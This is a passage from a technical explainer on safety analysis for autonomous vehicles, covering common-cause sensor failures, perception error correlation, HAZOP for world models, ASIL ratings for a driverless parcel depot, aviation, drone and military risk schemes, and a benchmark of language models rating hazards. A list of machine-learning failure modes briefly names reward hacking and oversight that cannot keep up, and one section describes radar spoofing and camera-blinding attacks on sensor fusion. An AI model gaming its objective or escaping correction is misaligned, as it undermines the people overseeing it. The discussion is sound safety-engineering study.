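Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that makes both sensors miss. The shared cause is a new minimal cut set with a probability of 0.001. Each sensor still misses 0.9 percent of pedestrians for reasons of its own, so the total is about

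*0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) + 0.00001 = 0.00109*

or 1.1 in 1,000. The hazard is ten times as likely as before, although each sensor on its own performs exactly as well. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and the share of failures with a common cause is the *beta factor*. Adding a third sensor with the same miss rate and the same shared cause would reduce the total by only 7 percent. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would reduce it by 45 percent.

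*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as highly resilient to bad weather, so fog is a weak candidate for a shared cause in this pair. More plausible candidates are a parked van that hides the person, a knock that shifts both sensors, or a timing fault that stops their data from lining up.

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which are combinations of the others. Only hardware, calibration and software faults count as faults under ISO 26262. Rain and glare fall under SOTIF, so a fault tree that lists only component failures will omit them. Their free software adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. A team could use it to check whether one cause degrades two sensors at once.

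BMW had to deal with shared causes for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the method with a simplified example. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A cautious estimate adds one miss to each count and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The braking decision fails when two or more sensors miss, so with independent misses

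*P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011*

or 1.1 in 100,000. Demonstrating the same figure by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so analysing the sensors separately needs a hundredth of the data.

The saving holds only if the sensors fail independently, which 1,000 encounters can hardly test. If some condition makes two of the sensors miss together once in 10,000 encounters, it would raise the true failure rate about tenfold, yet there is a 90 percent chance that the sample contains no such case.

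Werling and colleagues treat the independent calculation only as a first step. They warn that radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Rain can also shorten a car's detection range and lengthen its stopping distance. They find fault trees useful early on but too crude later, because a tree represents each event as either happening or not. It counts a late detection as a complete miss, even if the car would still have braked enough to soften the impact.

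They instead use *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each quantity has a probability that depends on its direct causes. Rain would have one arrow to detection distance and another to stopping distance. Simulating the network then produces short detection distances and long stopping distances together about as often as they occur together in wet weather. Deciding which arrows to draw still requires experts and experiments.

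### Why learned components fit badly

Engineers can often look up an electronic part's failure rate in a database, and its failures are close to random. A pedestrian detector with frozen weights does not wear out, and it will normally make the same mistake every time it is given the same image. Its miss rate is therefore the rate at which it receives images that it gets wrong.

Difficult encounters can make two sensors fail together even when no single fault affects both. Suppose one encounter in 20 is difficult, perhaps because the person is small, distant or partly hidden. In these encounters, each sensor misses a fifth of the people, independently of the other sensor. In the rest, neither misses anyone. Each sensor then misses 1 person in 100 overall. Both miss the person in 1 encounter in 500, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates would give 1 in 10,000.

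An engineer also cannot assume that a miss rate measured at one site will hold at another. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) note in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a model's performance depends on its training data and training environment. Even within one set of recordings, the miss rate can vary with distance. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same street scenes and checked 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 19 percent of objects within 10 metres and 77 percent of those beyond 50 metres. A single average would therefore overstate the miss rate in a cramped depot, where objects are close, and understate it on a fast road, where the car must detect objects farther away.

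Errors also cluster in time. If a detector misses someone in one camera frame, it is likely to miss them in the next, which is taken a fraction of a second later and looks almost the same. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software stops tracking a stationary car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the car in one frame out of ten. If misses were independent, the chance of missing it in every frame of a given run of 14 would be 1 in 100 trillion. If nine out of ten misses are followed by another miss, the chance is about 1 in 40, with the same overall miss rate.

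Perception errors can last for many seconds. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found a recording in which a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another, the software spent 19 seconds tracking an object that did not exist. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object is a silent failure, because the planning software gets no sign of the error.

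Many perception errors are harmless. Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error, and 65 to 93 percent fell below their thresholds for concern. An event such as "the detector misses a person within 10 metres of the van's path for more than half a second, in this depot, at dusk" is therefore more useful in a fault tree than "the detector misses an object". Engineers can estimate the probability of the narrower event if they have data from those conditions.

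### Measuring errors that occur together

Cao and colleagues wanted to know which sensor to trust where, but their counts also show how often both detectors missed the same object. In this table, the last column multiplies the two separate miss rates:

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
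| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

In every row, the detectors miss together more often than they would if their misses were independent. Within 10 metres, where a miss matters most, they do so 1.8 times as often. Under the shared-cause model in the worked example, roughly a fifth of each detector's misses at that range would have a common cause, so the example's assumption of a tenth does not look pessimistic.

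Cao and colleagues obtained these figures from research detectors run on single frames, so they are not failure rates for a car on sale. They counted an object as missed if the detector placed it too inaccurately. Their data has no radar, and they did not separate the results by weather or light. Better detectors would miss far fewer objects, but the remaining misses would not necessarily be independent, because they may well be the cases that are difficult for every sensor.

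Teams that want to measure how the errors of two of their sensors are correlated need error measurements from both at the same moments. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example that shows why separate error records are not enough. The typical errors of two sensors point in perpendicular directions, which makes them look unrelated, but one component of the first sensor's error has a 90 percent correlation with one component of the second's.

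Agreement between predictions is weak evidence that they are correct. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a road test at 25 mph in which a person partly hid a stop sign, and the predictions at first agreed that there was no sign.

A second sensor can still help. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) tested a combined tracker in two settings where radar alone missed many objects. Because the camera detected objects the radar missed, the combined tracker's miss rates were only about 0.25 and 0.3 percent. The tradeoff was false alarm rates of over 4 percent, partly because the tracker sometimes matched radar and camera data incorrectly.

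How the software combines the sensors matters as much as how many there are. The worked example assumes that either sensor can trigger the brakes. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), object detectors that combine camera and radar commonly let the camera propose objects and keep only the radar data that matches a proposal. If the camera then misses someone, the software discards the radar's detection. The fault tree for this design has no AND gate, a camera miss is a minimal cut set by itself, and the probability of the hazard rises to about 1 in 100. An analyst who drew the tree from the parts list alone would underestimate that probability by a factor of about 90.

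### Following an error from the scene to the world model

FMEA and fault trees need a list of the ways perception can go wrong. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapt HAZOP to produce this list. They focus on the world model because the software that makes driving decisions must treat it as true and has nothing else to check it against. They define a *hazardous internal system state* as one in which the world model, or the system's model of its own condition, differs significantly from reality.

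Their guide words are close to the usual HAZOP set, with meanings suited to perception. "No" means that the system misses something relevant, "as well as" means that it identifies something that is not there, and "other than" means that it misclassifies an object. They add "intermittent" for an object that comes and goes between images or keeps changing class.

The analysts apply these words to one piece of information at a time, such as the distance to the vehicle in front, and derive safety requirements from the deviations they find. For instance, "reverse" would make this distance negative, which is impossible, so the system must detect and reject such values. This requirement should be written down even though it may seem obvious. Molloy and McDermid recall a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

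They also list what can go wrong at each stage between the scene and the world model. The table gives their main categories, with requirements of the kind they propose:

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene to sensor | The sensor is dead, degraded or malfunctioning | Rain scatters the lidar's light | Monitor noise in the returning light and slow down when it changes |
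| Sensor to learned model | The model does not detect an object that is in the data | Trees partly hide pedestrians | Include partly hidden people in the training data |
| Sensor to learned model | The model misclassifies an object or detects one that is not there | The moon becomes an amber traffic light | Cross-check with another type of sensor |
| Learned model to world model | Sources contradict each other | The camera and the map disagree about where the road runs | Detect the conflict and switch to a more cautious mode |

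The lists include failure to detect an earlier error as a separate failure. A dead camera whose failure the system has detected is much less dangerous than one it still relies on.

The system can also compare perception with physical or legal limits. Sideways acceleration in a bend is *v²/r*, where *v* is speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. A car travelling at 20 metres per second in a bend of 200 metres radius accelerates sideways at 2 m/s². If the camera data gives a radius of 100 metres, the system calculates 4 m/s², which is above the normal limit of 3 m/s² that Molloy and McDermid cite. The system can infer from this conflict that either its speed or its perception is wrong, but not which.

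The method found realistic deviations for lane centring and cruise control, but it lists possibilities without probabilities. It also analyses each type of sensor separately. Molloy and McDermid expect perception systems to have many common-mode failures but leave them for later study. The method can therefore supply the basic events for a fault tree but not the dependencies between them. Molloy and McDermid also wrongly state that the car in Tempe identified the woman as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, when its software never did.

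By 2024, this analysis had become part of a larger set of methods. McDermid and colleagues use it to connect the assessment of the whole system with AMLAS, a method for assuring its learned components, by turning requirements on the vehicle into requirements on perception. For example, "stop for anyone in the van's path" might become "do not miss a person within 10 metres for more than five frames in a row". A companion analysis covers decisions that would be dangerous even if the world model were perfect.

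### Lists of machine-learning failure modes

An FMEA of a learned component also needs failure modes that come from how the component learns. One widely used list comes from a research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, which Ellis and colleagues summarise:

- *Negative side effects*: the system does its task but causes damage that its objective did not mention.
- *Reward hacking*: it scores well in a way its designers did not intend.
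- *Scalable supervision*: people cannot check enough of its behaviour to correct it.
- *Safe exploration*: it causes harm by trying things out while it learns.
- *Distributional shift*: it meets conditions unlike those in its training data.

Much of the list concerns systems that learn by trial and error, and Ellis and colleagues observe that research on it has focused more on artificial environments than on physical robots. Distributional shift is the entry most relevant to a frozen pedestrian detector. Ellis and colleagues also describe learned models as brittle, meaning that small changes in the input, from sensor noise or an attacker, can change the output.

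A scheme that Molloy and McDermid take from earlier work suits the "cause" column of an FMEA better. It separates three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits its task, the quality of the data it receives, and whether the system is operating within its intended use. If a detector misses a crouching worker, the model may never have learned that posture, the image may be too dark, or the depot may be using the van in a workshop it wasn't designed for. The respective remedies are more training images, better lighting, and a rule about where the van may go.

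Attacks need separate treatment. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests radar attacks that falsify distances, hide targets or create ghost targets. The radar attacks did less damage than attacks on the camera, mainly because the tested models relied on the camera for most of their output.

An occurrence rank is of little use for an attack, because past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do next. The independence assumption fails too, since an attacker can choose a moment when the other sensor is already performing poorly. A more cautious approach is to assume that the attack succeeds and calculate what else has to fail. In the worked example, an attacker who can blind the camera at will raises the probability of the hazard from 1.1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, because only the radar is left. If the van's software keeps only the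 radar data that matches a camera detection, blinding the camera is enough to cause the hazard.

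## Rating the risk of each hazard

A team needs to know how a hazard could arise and also decide how much effort to spend on preventing it. Teams that build road vehicles usually decide this with a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), the procedure in ISO 26262. They do it early, often before the design has enough detail for a fault tree.

### From malfunction to ASIL

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the steps. Analysts list the ways the system could malfunction and place each malfunction in the situations where it could do harm. ISO calls each pairing of a hazard with a situation a *hazardous event*. The analysts give it three classes: *severity* (S) for how badly people could be hurt, *exposure* (E) for how often the vehicle is in that situation, and *controllability* (C) for how easily someone could still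 avoid the harm. ISO's guidance describes the classes roughly as follows:

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90 to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1 to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% could |
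| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

Each scale also has a class 0, for no injuries, almost impossible situations and events that anyone could control. The three classes together determine the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL). ISO prints the result as a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same answer:

*S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM*

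If any class is 0, the event is rated QM. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A and 18 give QM.

Adding class numbers makes more sense here than multiplying ranks does in an FMEA. A situation one exposure class higher is roughly ten times as common, and a failure to avoid the harm is roughly ten times as likely one controllability class higher, so adding these steps amounts to multiplying the underlying probabilities. Severity has no such measured scale, so treating a step from severe to fatal injury as equal to a tenfold change in exposure is a value judgement.

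Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, published most of the reasoning behind their classes, which companies rarely do. Their vehicle shields road-works crews on German motorways. It follows the crew along the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board, but a person drives it to the site at up to 90 km/h. Hard steering by the vehicle itself on that drive rates D because the crash could be fatal (S3), the drive is part of every job (E4), and nobody can correct full steering (C3). If the vehicle brakes fully by itself in a convoy, the driver behind will probably hit it at moderate speed while wearing a seat belt, so severity drops to S2 and the rating to C. With gentler braking, the driver behind has a better chance of reacting (C2), and the rating falls to B.

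The ASIL sets how hard developers must work to make a malfunction rare, since none of the three classes covers how often it occurs. For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives targets of at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for ASIL D and one in 10 million hours for C and B. Software has no comparable target because its errors come from wrong specifications and coding mistakes. A higher ASIL therefore means a stricter software development process. A pedestrian detector could run on hardware that meets the D target and still miss one person in 100.

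For each hazardous event, the analysts write a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement such as "prevent unintended steering", and give it the event's ASIL. Parts that help meet the goal inherit that ASIL. A part that serves several goals takes the highest of their ASILs.

### The depot ratings

Pandey and colleagues used the procedure of Stolte and colleagues for the parcel depot. The depot's eight hazardous events start from loss of the van's obstacle detection, loss of its brakes, unintended acceleration, a lost radio link, a delayed radio link, blind building sensors, a wrong prediction by the central computer, and an emergency stop that does not work. Pandey and colleagues derived six safety goals from these events and rated them in three situations. They defined low speed as under 10 mph and high speed as 10 to 25 mph.

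| Safety goal | Low speed, people kept out | High speed, people kept out | High speed, people present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles independently and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes stop the van despite any single failure | QM | QM | B |
| The van stays within its limits on speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The building's sensors detect obstacles in the van's path | QM | A | C |
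| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a depot should begin with slow vans and no people, then raise the speed, and only then let people in. The plan is sensible in outline, but readers cannot check the ratings because the severity, exposure and controllability classes behind them are missing. Pandey and colleagues attribute the ASIL C ratings to S3 severity with high exposure and low controllability. S3 with the highest exposure and the lowest controllability would give ASIL D, so at least one of those two classes must be less extreme.

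It is possible to work backwards. One set of classes that reproduces all 18 ratings has these values:

- Severity is S3 at high speed and S2 at low speed, except that unintended acceleration stays at S3 because a van that speeds up by itself does not stay slow.
- Exposure is E3 when people are present and E1 when the depot keeps them out.
- Controllability is C3 for the speed limit, the building's sensors and the emergency stop, C2 for the van's detection and brakes, and C1 for the radio link.

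For instance, the building's sensors get 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 (C) with fast vans and people, 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 (A) with fast vans alone, and 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 (QM) with slow vans alone. Pandey and colleagues may have reasoned differently, but the reconstruction shows how sensitive the results are to the scores. An exposure of E3 would mean that a van spends at most a tenth of its operating time in the dangerous situation. In a busy yard where people walk wherever they like, a van could easily be near someone more often than that. Exposure would then be E4, and every rating in the right-hand column would rise by one level, making three of the six goals D.

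The same classes can fill a gap in the published table. Pandey and colleagues leave out one of the four combinations of speed and access, slow vans with people present, which may be how many depots would want to operate. In the reconstruction, the speed limit is rated C in this situation, the building's sensors and the emergency stop are rated B, and the van's own detection and brakes are rated A. Low speed alone therefore does not keep all the ratings at QM or A.

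### Testing the reasoning behind the ratings

Pandey and colleagues rate the two goals for the van's obstacle detection and brakes B, one level below the strictest goals. They justify this by saying that the automatic emergency brake provides some controllability even without help from the building. The argument is circular because either of the failures being rated would disable the automatic brake. One goal guards against losing the obstacle detection that triggers it, and the other guards against losing the brakes it needs to work.

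The credit is doubtful even when everything works. By definition, a van in the high-speed range needs more than 10 metres to stop, but its on-board sensors reach only 10 metres. If the sensors first detect a person at that distance, the brake can make the impact less severe but cannot prevent it. The emergency-stop buttons have a similar problem, because they act on vans within 10 metres of the button, and a fast van that close cannot stop before it reaches the person pressing it.

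The three-second radio timeout is twice as long as it should be at 15 mph, and the problem is worse at 25 mph, the top of the high-speed range. A van at that speed covers about 34 metres in three seconds, so the timeout would have to be about 0.9 seconds to keep the distance within the sensors' 10 metres. The radio link has the lowest ratings in the table. If the analysts rated it so low because a van that loses the link stops by itself, they made an arithmetical error.

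All eight events start from a malfunction, as ISO 26262 requires. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this approach assumes a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ATG's car in Tempe had no reported fault, and a depot detector that misses a crouching worker because its training data had too few such images may not have one either. The QM ratings do not cover these cases, for which the depot needs a SOTIF analysis. ISO 26262 also defines harm only as injury to people, so a van that crushes an empty van is outside its scope.

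The table also rates the hazards one at a time, without adding up their risks. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the usual practice is to reduce each hazard until none poses an unreasonable risk by itself, but a worker in the yard is exposed to all eight at once.

### Controllability without a driver

A driver can greatly lower a hazard's rating. In one row of the analysis by Stolte and colleagues, the protective vehicle speeds up by itself while a person is driving it in a convoy. The crash could be fatal (S3) and the drive is routine (E4), but the analysis rates the event QM because the driver has time to react and will brake by instinct (C0). If nobody could react, the controllability class would be C3 and the rating D.

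Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the standard's definition of controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". They conclude that engineers cannot apply this definition directly to a driverless vehicle. Engineers have tried several workarounds.

The simplest approach is to assume the worst controllability rating, C3. Schildbach expects this rating to apply generally in automated vehicles, because the occupant may be blind, untrained or otherwise unable to drive. Every potentially fatal event then rates at least ASIL A, however rare the situation. This is cautious, but it gives many safety goals high ratings, which makes development expensive.

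Stolte and colleagues take another approach, arguing that the controllability of a vehicle without passengers depends on what surrounding road users can do. If the protective vehicle drifts slowly into the traffic lane, a car driver with a clear view can easily avoid it (C1), but a truck driver whose view is blocked by another truck will find this harder (C2). Someone standing between the vehicle and a broken-down car can step aside because the vehicle moves so slowly. The team therefore rated the detection of obstacles ahead, including people, as QM.

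That result is surprising for a driverless vehicle and depends heavily on the 12 km/h limit. It also assumes the person is looking. A worker in the depot can step out of a slow van's way if they see it coming, but not if they are crouching with their back to it. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that their severity and controllability classes come purely from expert judgement.

Some engineers count the system's actions as well as the driver's when they rate controllability. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines controllability as what "the driver or system" can do to prevent or mitigate the hazard. Under this definition an automatic brake counts, but the paper does not explain how to avoid crediting a system with control over a hazard that its own failure caused.

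Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose a more careful version. They divide controllability into *transferability*, the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup that brings it to a safe state in time, and *predictability*, how well people nearby can anticipate what it will do. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst). The combined class is

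*C = min(3, T + penalty)*

where *T* is the transferability class and the penalty is 0 for predictability classes 0 and 1, 1 for class 2, and 2 for class 3. A vehicle with a reliable but limited backup (T1) whose stops sometimes confuse cyclists (P2) would get min(3, 1 + 1) = C2. They offer the formula as an illustration and accept that a standards body might prefer another, such as taking the worse of the two classes.

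The proposal is useful because it requires evidence. A team must state the conditions, the fault, the time available, the measured success rate and its margin of error. It must also compare the class the backup was designed to meet with the class that tests support in a particular scene. For example, the depot team might claim T1 for the automatic brake, but tests in vans travelling too fast to stop within their sensor range might support only T3. Shinde and colleagues treat a two-class gap as enough to invalidate the claim unless the team changes the design or the operating conditions.

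However, a backup with top marks for both measures gives C0, and if a team enters C0 in ISO's table, the event rates QM. Nobody would then have to develop the backup to any safety standard, including the one that earned it those marks. Shinde and colleagues try to prevent this by presenting their class as supporting evidence that does not replace the official one. They also generally forbid a team that credits a backup as controllability from crediting it again as a safety measure that meets the resulting ASIL. They allow an exception if the backup is part of the system as the analysts defined it and the analysts can show that it would be available in the event.

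An automatic brake can therefore reasonably count towards controllability only for hazards that leave it working, such as a wrong path from the central computer. Even then, the strict requirement should move to the brake. Stolte and colleagues moved a requirement in this way for the steering of the protective vehicle. They first rated the goal of staying on the hard shoulder D, then added a limit on the steering angle so that a fault would make the vehicle drift out slowly and give other drivers time to react. The goal's rating fell to B, but the steering limit was rated D.

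ISO 26262 credits redundancy through *ASIL decomposition*. If two parts can each meet a safety goal alone and are sufficiently independent, the team may develop each to a lower level than the goal's. For example, two parts developed to ASIL A can together meet an ASIL B goal. The depot team could have used this for the building's sensors and the van's detection if it had shown that no common cause, such as a parked van hiding a worker from both, would make both fail.

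### Three other ways to rate risk

Other industries give the analyst a different thing to rate and use the result differently:

| Scheme | What the analyst rates | What determines the rating | What the rating sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA (road vehicles) | A malfunction in a driving situation | Severity, exposure, controllability | Strictness of development |
| Functional hazard assessment (aircraft) | The failure of a function | Severity | Highest allowed probability of failure |
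| SORA (drones) | A planned operation | The drone, the people below, the aircraft nearby | Safety objectives and the strength of evidence for them |
| MIL-STD-882E (military systems) | A software function | Severity and control authority | Required analysis and testing |

#### Aircraft

In a *functional hazard assessment* (FHA), analysts list an aircraft's functions and work out the effect of losing each one in each phase of flight. The severity of the effect determines how often the failure may occur. For large airliners, regulators allow a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one. No test programme lasts a billion hours, so testing alone can't show that a design meets the strictest limit. An FHA has no controllability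 class that could reduce the requirement, but a failure that overloads the pilots counts as more severe.

In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center examined how well functional hazard assessment (FHA) suits aircraft with more autonomy. They consider FHA adequate for conventional aircraft. They warn that a mistake in an FHA is serious because engineers can test a design rigorously against the wrong requirements.

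The main gap they identify arises when the pilot's work moves into the design. Pilots are expected to handle dangerous weather, and aviation has treated a failure to do so as human error, to be addressed through training and licensing. If software has that job, its failure to detect the weather is a design hazard that the FHA must include. The analysts also have to consider hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as two systems interacting badly, and write requirements for the resilience that pilots used to provide.

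Severity is also harder to fix in advance. Losing an unmanned aircraft on a disaster-relief flight may hurt nobody in the countryside but kill people in a city. A drone that fights wildfires may watch the fire on one flight and deliver supplies on the next, so its functions change too. Mbaye and colleagues note that the current guidance, ARP4761A, specifies what the table must contain but gives very little detail on how to identify functions or account for interactions, so the results can depend on who does the analysis.

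They propose to search incident reports for hazards, describe the aircraft's functions in a formal model, and simulate many scenarios, with updates as the design changes. Their method is an untested concept. They acknowledge that simulations take a lot of work to set up and still reflect the analyst's assumptions.

#### Drones

The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA) starts from the flight instead of the machine's functions. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed it for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need the full certification of an airliner. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024.

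The operator first finds a *ground risk class* from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Each tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one. A drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres per second gets class 3 where there are fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, class 6 where there are between 500 and 5,000, and class 1 over an area that the operator keeps clear of people. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class.

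The operator then rates the chance of meeting crewed aircraft and combines the two results into a level from I to VI. With few crewed aircraft nearby, the example drone would need level II over the countryside and level V over the town. The level sets how well the operator must meet a list of safety objectives and how strong the evidence must be. The objectives cover matters such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design.

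SORA handles the variation in severity that concerns Mbaye and colleagues by giving the same drone different levels in different places. It also gives the operator a reason to choose a safer route. But a level for the whole flight does not identify which failure would bring the drone down, so designers still need methods such as FMEA and fault trees. The depot ratings use a little of this approach, because they depend on whether the site keeps people out.

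#### Military software

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) rates most hazards by combining severity with probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has. The standard's reason, quoted by the software-tool company LDRA, is that engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software the way they do for hardware.

The standard has five control categories. In category 1, "autonomous", the software controls hazardous equipment and nothing else can prevent an accident. In category 2, "semi-autonomous", an independent safeguard or a person has time to intervene. The remaining categories cover software that needs other parts to act before harm can occur, software that only supplies information for decisions, and software with no effect on safety. The category and the severity of the hazard together determine a *criticality index* from 1, the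 most critical, to 5. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing, while index 4 requires only safety testing. According to slides from the US defence industry association NDIA, a team that skips the required tasks assigns the hazard a risk level based on the index.

This scheme treats the depot's automatic brake differently from how a HARA does. An independent brake that has time to act would move the central computer's path planner from category 1 to category 2. But if the accident could kill someone, both categories give index 1, so the planner needs the same analysis and testing with or without the brake, even though the brake reduces the risk.

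Control authority suits autonomous systems because a team can determine it without guessing a failure rate or imagining a driver. The required tasks suit learned components less well, since a neural network's code reveals little about what the network will do. According to slides NDIA published in 2023, the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. The current edition has changed little since. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended version of September 2023 as current. A working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, according to NDIA, and a successor, MIL-STD-882F, was still a possibility.

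In *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, LaRue and Ruiz (2025) find no direct alignment between the risk levels of ISO 26262 and MIL-STD-882E, although analyses done for one can support the other. A supplier that sells an ASIL D brake controller to an army that uses MIL-STD-882E would therefore have to rate it again.

### Can language models do the rating?

Risk rating takes a lot of expert time, which is a reason to automate it. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do it. They collected 3,000 anonymised HARA cases from industrial car projects, all about one malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force. The cases vary in road, weather, speed and traffic. They gave nine models a description of each situation and asked for the hazardous event, the people at risk, the three classes, the ASIL and a safety goal.

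The models were good at naming who was at risk but poor at rating the risk. The best result for the ASIL was a *macro-F1* of 0.261, from GPT-5.5. To calculate this score, one takes each rating in turn and finds the model's *precision* (the share of its answers with that rating that are right) and its *recall* (the share of true cases with that rating that it finds). These combine into

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

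Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each rating, and a perfect score is 1. It gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, which matters here because the dataset has many QM cases and fewer serious ones. Suppose 60 percent of cases were QM and the rest A, B or C. A program that always answered QM would be right 60 percent of the time, but its F1 would be 0.75 for QM and 0 for the other ratings, for a macro-F1 of 0.19. GPT-5.5 chose the right ASIL in 41.5 percent of cases. Another model was right in 53.3 percent but had a slightly lower macro-F1 than GPT-5.5.

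Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules for comparison, such as rating severity as S3 whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. The rules scored 0.171 on ASIL and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, they beat 13.

Controllability was one of the two main sources of error. In one example, a car is slowing from 40 km/h while a person crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1 because the driver has room to stop, which gave the event an overall rating of B. A model agreed with them on severity and exposure but chose C3, which raised the overall rating to D. That mistake would waste effort, but rating a serious hazard too low is more dangerous, because a hazard wrongly rated QM receives no special safety work.

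With *chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks the models to reason step by step before answering, they made the dangerous mistake of rating A, B and C cases QM much more often. Across the nine models, the share of these cases rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. For C, the most serious rating in the dataset, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. But the prompting improved the models' estimates of how quickly the car must respond to a fault.

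The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90 percent of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That figure covers all the annotations, including the written descriptions, so their agreement on the ASIL alone could be higher or lower. They were also reviewing analyses from earlier workshops, which probably made agreement easier than rating from scratch. The 90 percent figure is not directly comparable with 0.261, because the two numbers measure different things.

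The test covers only one type of malfunction, and most of the difficulty lies in judging what a driver could do, so it is weak evidence of how models would rate hazards in driverless vehicles. A team that uses a model to draft ratings should have an engineer check the QM results first, because nobody would otherwise look at them again.

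## Analysing unsafe control: System-Theoretic Process Analysis

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) starts from commands, whereas a HARA starts from a malfunction and an FMEA starts from a part that fails. Analysts ask which commands could put the system into a hazardous state, in what circumstances, and what could lead a person or a computer to give them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the method from the premise that accidents can arise from inadequate control even when every part works as specified.

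### Accidents without a broken part

Control has a broad meaning here. Software controls the brakes, a supervisor controls the vehicle, and a company controls the supervisor through training and rules. Each of these *controllers* sends commands, or *control actions*, and receives *feedback* about their effect. It chooses commands using a *process model*, which represents the current state of whatever it controls. Unsafe commands can result from a wrong process model, from late feedback, or from two controllers whose rules are each sensible but conflict with each other.

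The Tempe crash fits this description. No part of the car failed, but ATG's design decisions left the software slow to brake and the operator without a timely alert. An analyst drawing a fault tree could add such design decisions as events, but the method does not prompt anyone to look for them. In an STPA, the analyst would start from "the car does not brake for a person in its path" and ask what the process model could contain at that moment. One answer is a stationary object. (This is much easier to see after the crash than before it.)

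*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) credits Leveson with the insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, but it gives no count to support "most". The method depends only on some accidents beginning this way, and the Tempe accident is enough to establish that.

### The steps, worked on a delivery drone

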